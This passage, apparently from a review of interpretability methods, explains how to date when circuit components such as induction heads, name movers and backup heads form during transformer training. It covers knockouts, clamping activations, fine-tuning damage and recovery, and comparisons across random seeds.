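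An attention pattern still doesn't show that a circuit works. In Dong's measurements, exact copying took about 1.27 times as long to appear as the induction mechanism. A head can also show signs of specialisation well before it shows the pattern. Xu estimated how many independent directions the outputs of one induction head in Pythia 1B varied along. This number had risen from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head showed no induction pattern. The pattern was present at 6.3 billion tokens, so the choice of measure can change the date by a factor of about twelve.

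The evidence that induction appears early in Pythia is good and doesn't depend on how the model responds to knockouts. Claims about when a particular induction head started or stopped mattering are much weaker if they rest on single knockouts.

### Tracking four measures together

A more reliable procedure follows the model's behaviour, direct effects, single knockouts and joint knockouts through the same checkpoints:

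1. Measure the intact model on a fixed set of prompts. Record the logit difference as well as the accuracy, because accuracy is insensitive near chance and near 100%. A model may also perform below chance, as Pythia does early in training on IOI sentences. Knocking out a component that favours the wrong name should then raise the logit difference.
2. Search for relevant components at every checkpoint and keep everything found at any of them. Starting from the final circuit would miss heads that the model used earlier. The search method should stay the same, because methods disagree even about a single model. Two that Li and Subramani compared produced circuits with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23.
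3. Measure the direct effect of each component at every checkpoint. For a component that works through others, use path patching to measure its effect on them, and check its attention pattern.
4. Knock out each component separately, using the same replacement inputs at all checkpoints and at least two kinds of replacement. Compare the damage with that from random components in the same layers, and test the knockout on an unrelated task.
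5. Knock out each main component together with its suspected backups. Use one fixed group for the entire run so that the points on the curve are comparable, and repeat the search for backups at each checkpoint in case they change.
6. Date each measure separately with several thresholds. Report the interval between the last checkpoint below the threshold and the first one above it, and add checkpoints inside that interval if they exist.

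Early checkpoints also need high numerical precision. Xu had to use 32-bit numbers for Pythia because some attention values early in training were too small for the 16-bit format.

The four dates mark different events. Behaviour shows when the model could do the task, and the direct effect shows when a component began writing the answer. A single knockout shows when the model came to depend on that component, and a joint knockout shows when it came to depend on the group. If the dates agree, compensation is unlikely to have affected them much. The table gives the most likely explanation for some common disagreements, assuming the model can do the task throughout.

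| Direct effect | Single knockout | Joint knockout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Steady | A backup became better at compensating |
| Steady | Rises | Steady | A backup became worse at compensating |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Another component in the group took over |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | More cancellation, or a backup outside the group |
| Near zero | Large | Large | The component works through other components |

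If more cancellation seems likely, the researcher can test for erasure as described earlier. If there is no erasure, the next step is to freeze the final normalisation and then search for more backups.

If another component seems to have taken over, the researcher can compare knockouts at checkpoints before and after the change. If a head gradually took on the work, its direct effect in the intact model should grow over training. If it was already a backup, it should also respond when the researcher removes the original head at the earlier checkpoint.

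When the model can't yet do the task, a component's direct effect can still show that it has started to write the answer, but a knockout that has no effect shows very little. Inserting the component's output from a later checkpoint usually won't help, because the rest of the network may not yet be able to use it. The researcher can still date the component's own behaviour, such as its attention pattern, and wait to date its contribution to the task until the model's performance differs measurably from chance.

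## Establishing which component formed first

If a finished model has a main component A and a backup component B, knocking them out can't show which one learned the task first, because at least four histories can produce the same pair. B may have performed the task first, before A took over. A and B may have developed together. B may have learned its behaviour from other kinds of text, so that it is a backup only by accident. Or B may have developed when A was already performing the task.

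### What each history predicts at earlier checkpoints

The table gives invented results, in logits, for task sentences and for other text. In the finished model, A adds 2 logits to the right answer, and B adds nothing but can replace 1.5 of those logits. The other rows show one earlier checkpoint under each history. The three "Remove" columns show how much the logit difference falls.

| History | Direct effect of A | Direct effect of B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Direct effect of B on other text |
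|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, all histories | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B came first | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B grew together | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| B learned from other text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B came after A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If B came first, there should be a period when removing B does as much damage as removing both. B's direct effect should then fall as A's rises, while the joint effect stays high. A displaced head can become a standby only if its replacement is in an earlier layer, because a head can respond only to what earlier layers write. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M, which moved names for a while early in training, is in layer 4, so it can't be a standby for any head in layer 4 or later.

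*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a possible handover between two heads that help a 14-million-parameter model interpret ambiguous words. Removing head 3.1 hurt performance earlier in pretraining, and removing head 3.2 hurt it later. Removing both hurt it more consistently throughout. The timing matched when each head developed, which makes a handover more likely than a change in compensation. But both heads are in layer 3, so neither can respond to the loss of the other.

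If A and B grew together, their direct effects should rise over the same checkpoints. At first, knocking out both should have roughly the sum of their separate knockout effects, as happens when two components learn from a shared error signal, and B's contribution should shrink later. Widely spaced checkpoints can make any pair appear to have grown together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training across models, during or just before the models began to do the IOI task, so checkpoints several billion tokens apart could miss the order.

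If B learned from other text, removing it should hurt performance on that text earlier in training than on the task sentences. Learning from other text would explain where B's ability came from, but not whether A or B formed first. It can also look like displacement. If the rest of the circuit forms before A, B may do the task for a while, and a researcher who tests only task sentences will conclude that B learned the task first. Rushing and Nanda saw that the backup name movers were active on other text in the finished model, but such activity doesn't settle the question.

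If B formed after A, removing A should at first do as much damage as removing both. As B becomes able to compensate, the knockout effect of A should fall while its direct effect stays the same.

Conditional co-ablation can't be used to find B at a checkpoint where A hasn't formed yet, because there is no main set to remove. Attention patterns might work instead. Gong and colleagues also ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their attention from the end of the sentence, without any knockouts, and the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Negative heads attend to the right name too, so the researcher still has to check that a candidate raises the name's score.

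### Clamping activations throughout training

Checkpoints can show that component A formed before component B, but not whether B needed A to form. Testing that requires changing the training run. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called clamping, inspired by optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of living neurons. Clamping overwrites chosen activations at every training step, and the rest of the network learns with those values in place. An ordinary knockout also overwrites activations, but only after the network has stopped learning.

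The model was a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from input to input, so the model could find the answer only in the context. For a while it guessed between the two labels and was right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

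Removing any single second-layer head from the finished model had almost no effect, except for Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1%. Yet Head 3 reached 98% accuracy with the other seven heads switched off, and those seven did about as well without Head 3. The network had become redundant even though it was trained without dropout. No later layer could respond to a knockout, so these heads share the work rather than serve as backups.

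The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Each of these networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the task, but later than the full network did. The model therefore didn't need several induction heads, although having more seems to have made learning faster.

Head 3 learned fastest on its own and also emerged first in the full network, which suggests a race between heads. But the rest of the order didn't match. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest on its own. When the researchers trained Head 3 with one other head at a time, the loss curves came close to the full network's, but the order in which the pairs learned still didn't predict the order in the full network.

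Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that the later heads learn to correct the errors Head 3 leaves. On its own, Head 3 got 1,553 of the 78,400 training examples wrong. If other heads had specialised in these examples, they should have done unusually well on them, but most did worse than usual. Head 5, for instance, got 56% of these examples right, compared with 65% of all examples. In another test, the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only its copying could go wrong. Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, made almost no mistakes on those two.

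### Supplying a finished part instead of removing one

Clamping can also give the network a part that already works, which shows how quickly the remaining parts learn when they don't have to wait for it. A toy model makes clear why this matters. Suppose a circuit has three parts of strength a, b and c, its output is their product, and the right output is 1:

loss = (1 − abc)² / 2

Gradient descent increases a in proportion to (1 − abc) × bc, which is about 0.01 if all three parts start at 0.1. If the researcher clamps b and c at 1, the value is 0.9, so a initially grows about 90 times as fast. The time at which a forms in the ordinary run therefore depends largely on b and c.

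Singh and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in their transformer. With nothing clamped, the sudden improvement came after about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied a perfect first layer, which gives each token information about what came before it, the improvement came after about 75,000. When they supplied the entire matching operation, which directs attention to the right label, the network learned to copy that label without a plateau or a jump. From these and similar runs, they concluded that the first layer's work, the matching and the copying interact to produce the jump.

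A checkpoint analysis would not have shown all of this. The researchers inserted perfect matching into each checkpoint of an ordinary run and measured the loss. Copying appeared to form abruptly, because in that run the model had learned it alongside the other parts.

Clamping has its own complications. The researchers first tried fixing the first layer's weights to those of a finished network. The second layer learned much faster if that network had started from the same initial weights, presumably because with different ones the layer had to read the information from a different part of the residual stream. They therefore clamped activations instead. The number of clamped heads also mattered. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely, possibly because this stopped some of them from helping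 with copying.

### What could have happened and what did happen

If a researcher disables A throughout training and B learns the task, the result shows that B could learn it without A, but not that B did so in the original run. Without A, the error stays large for longer, so B receives a stronger training signal than it did originally. In the earlier example of two parts that learn to add up to 1, the weaker part ended at 0.2 when both trained together. With the stronger part disabled from the start, the weaker one would grow to 1.

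The experiment also can't distinguish between the four histories, because B could learn the task without A under any of them. Head 1, for example, learned the task on its own but emerged late, even though it had emerged early in the full network. Only the checkpoints of the original run show when it emerged in that run.

Disabling A can refute the claim that B needed it, if B forms anyway. If B fails to form, the result is harder to interpret, because B may have depended on A or the intervention may have disrupted training in some other way. Disabling an unrelated component of the same size for the same period would provide a control.

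A researcher can stay closer to the original training run by resuming from one of its checkpoints and continuing with the same data in the same order. If A is disabled from step 20,000 onwards, for example, everything before that step is unchanged. If B's contribution grows as soon as A is disabled, before any weights change, B was already a backup. If it grows only over the next few thousand steps, B is learning something it might never have learned if A had not been disabled.

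### Did one ability depend on another?

More recent experiments use training interventions to test claims that one component depends on another. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. In the 12 language models they studied, many function vector heads had started as induction heads. They speculated that induction makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn.

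Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a one-billion-parameter model. To weaken the training signal for copying, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the training data. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. A control model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out, showed that the smaller number of training tokens did not cause the drop. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without loss on the predictable tokens.

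That model still learned tasks in which the answer isn't in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. On 34 such tasks, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. The ability appeared at about the same time in both models, and function vector heads still formed.

Strong copying is therefore not a prerequisite for this ability. However, weak induction heads did form, so the experiment can't show what would happen without any induction heads. It also doesn't contradict what Yin and Steinhardt observed, because function vector heads may develop from induction heads in ordinary training even though they can form in another way.

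A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion for the induction head itself. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a simple transformer to 19 parameters, three of which make up an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly sooner than usual, so it did not need the other 16 to change.

A later mechanism can also depend on an earlier one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, changed the character task so that each character always had the same label in training. The network first found the answer by matching characters within the input. Later it relied on the labels it had memorised, using the input only to narrow the choice to the two labels shown. During this change, the second-layer heads stayed almost the same, while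 the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads that carry out the final strategy therefore formed before that strategy became dominant.

To find out whether the two strategies helped each other, the researchers trained networks on data that only matching could solve. The networks learned slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers fixed the second layer to its final weights from the ordinary run, which had ended up relying on memorised labels. That run had passed through a matching stage, which could have left traces in the weights, so the researchers trained another network on data that matching couldn't solve and used its second layer instead. Matching still formed quickly, but only when the second layer's weights were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training.

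When the researchers moved this other network to the ordinary data, matching appeared briefly if they did so early, but not at all if the memorised strategy had already formed. This is stronger evidence about order than a knockout in a finished model could give, because it shows that matching could appear only if it came first. Checkpoints from the ordinary run confirm that it did.

### Damage and recovery under fine-tuning

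Further training can change which heads are main components and which are backups. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences. The logit difference rose from about 3.55 to 6.32 after one epoch and 26.83 after 100. Existing heads did the same jobs more strongly, and some new heads joined them. The negative name movers also became stronger, even though they work against the right answer.

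One of the known backups, L10H10, became a name mover. After three epochs of fine-tuning, its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 logits, and its attention resembled that of the original name movers. A researcher who saw only the fine-tuned model would list it among the main components, with no sign that it had been a backup. L10H10 first learned to copy names during pretraining, so the change during fine-tuning doesn't show when that happened.

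Self-repair after the removal of L9H9, a name mover, also grew during fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that dropout and the stronger circuit increased the number of backups, but they did not test this. They measured self-repair in logits rather than as a share of the head's contribution, and repair by the final normalisation grows with the logit difference. Some increase would therefore be expected even without new backups.

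They also fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings. In one version, each sentence ended with the repeated name, so the example about Mary and John ended with "John" instead of "Mary". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name movers now raised the repeated name's score, the negative name movers lowered it, and removing the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. In another version, the sentences ended with random names. After three epochs, "Mary" still had the highest logit in an example prompt, at 21.70, but "Elizabeth" had reached 21.40.

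Retraining on correct sentences restored performance in both cases. The researchers searched for the circuit again and found one that resembled the original, with some additional heads. On their own, the recovered circuits reproduced 95% of the model's performance in the random-name case and 96% in the repeated-name case. A second task, in which the model completes a date with a later year, gave similar results. The probability of later years minus that of earlier ones fell to −97% after training on wrong dates and returned to 94% after retraining. An attention head that had dropped out of the circuit also came back.

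Knocking out heads in the recovered models would show much the same heads doing much the same jobs as before, even though the circuit had broken down and re-formed, so little about a circuit's past can be inferred from its finished form. The recovery doesn't show how the circuit originally formed either, because retraining started from pretrained weights and used only sentences that exercise this circuit, whereas pretraining started from random weights and used varied text.

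### What other random seeds add

A random seed fixes the choices that training leaves to chance, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training the same model from several seeds shows whether its components typically form in a particular order or did so by chance in one run. In the 2024 study, Singh and colleagues used five sets of initial weights. Heads that learned quickly on their own tended to become the strongest in the full network, but a head's strength was more closely related to its accuracy when used alone. Changing only the order of the data made little or no difference.

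*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines how often each of three competing induction circuits wins in a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. It follows seven parts of these circuits through 12 seeds, and the parts that grow together show which circuit has won in each run.

A researcher comparing A and B across seeds has to identify them by what they do, since a head with the same number may do something different in another run. The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If A formed before B in all 12 runs, the opposite order could still occur in up to 22% of runs at the usual 95% confidence level. With five runs, the limit is 45%.

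Repeating training with different seeds is expensive for large models. The main results of Şahin and colleagues come from one seed per condition, with two supplementary runs. Even many seeds would give only the probability of each order. If A came first in 90% of runs, it would be reasonable to guess that A also came first in a released model whose checkpoints are lost, but A could have formed later in that model.
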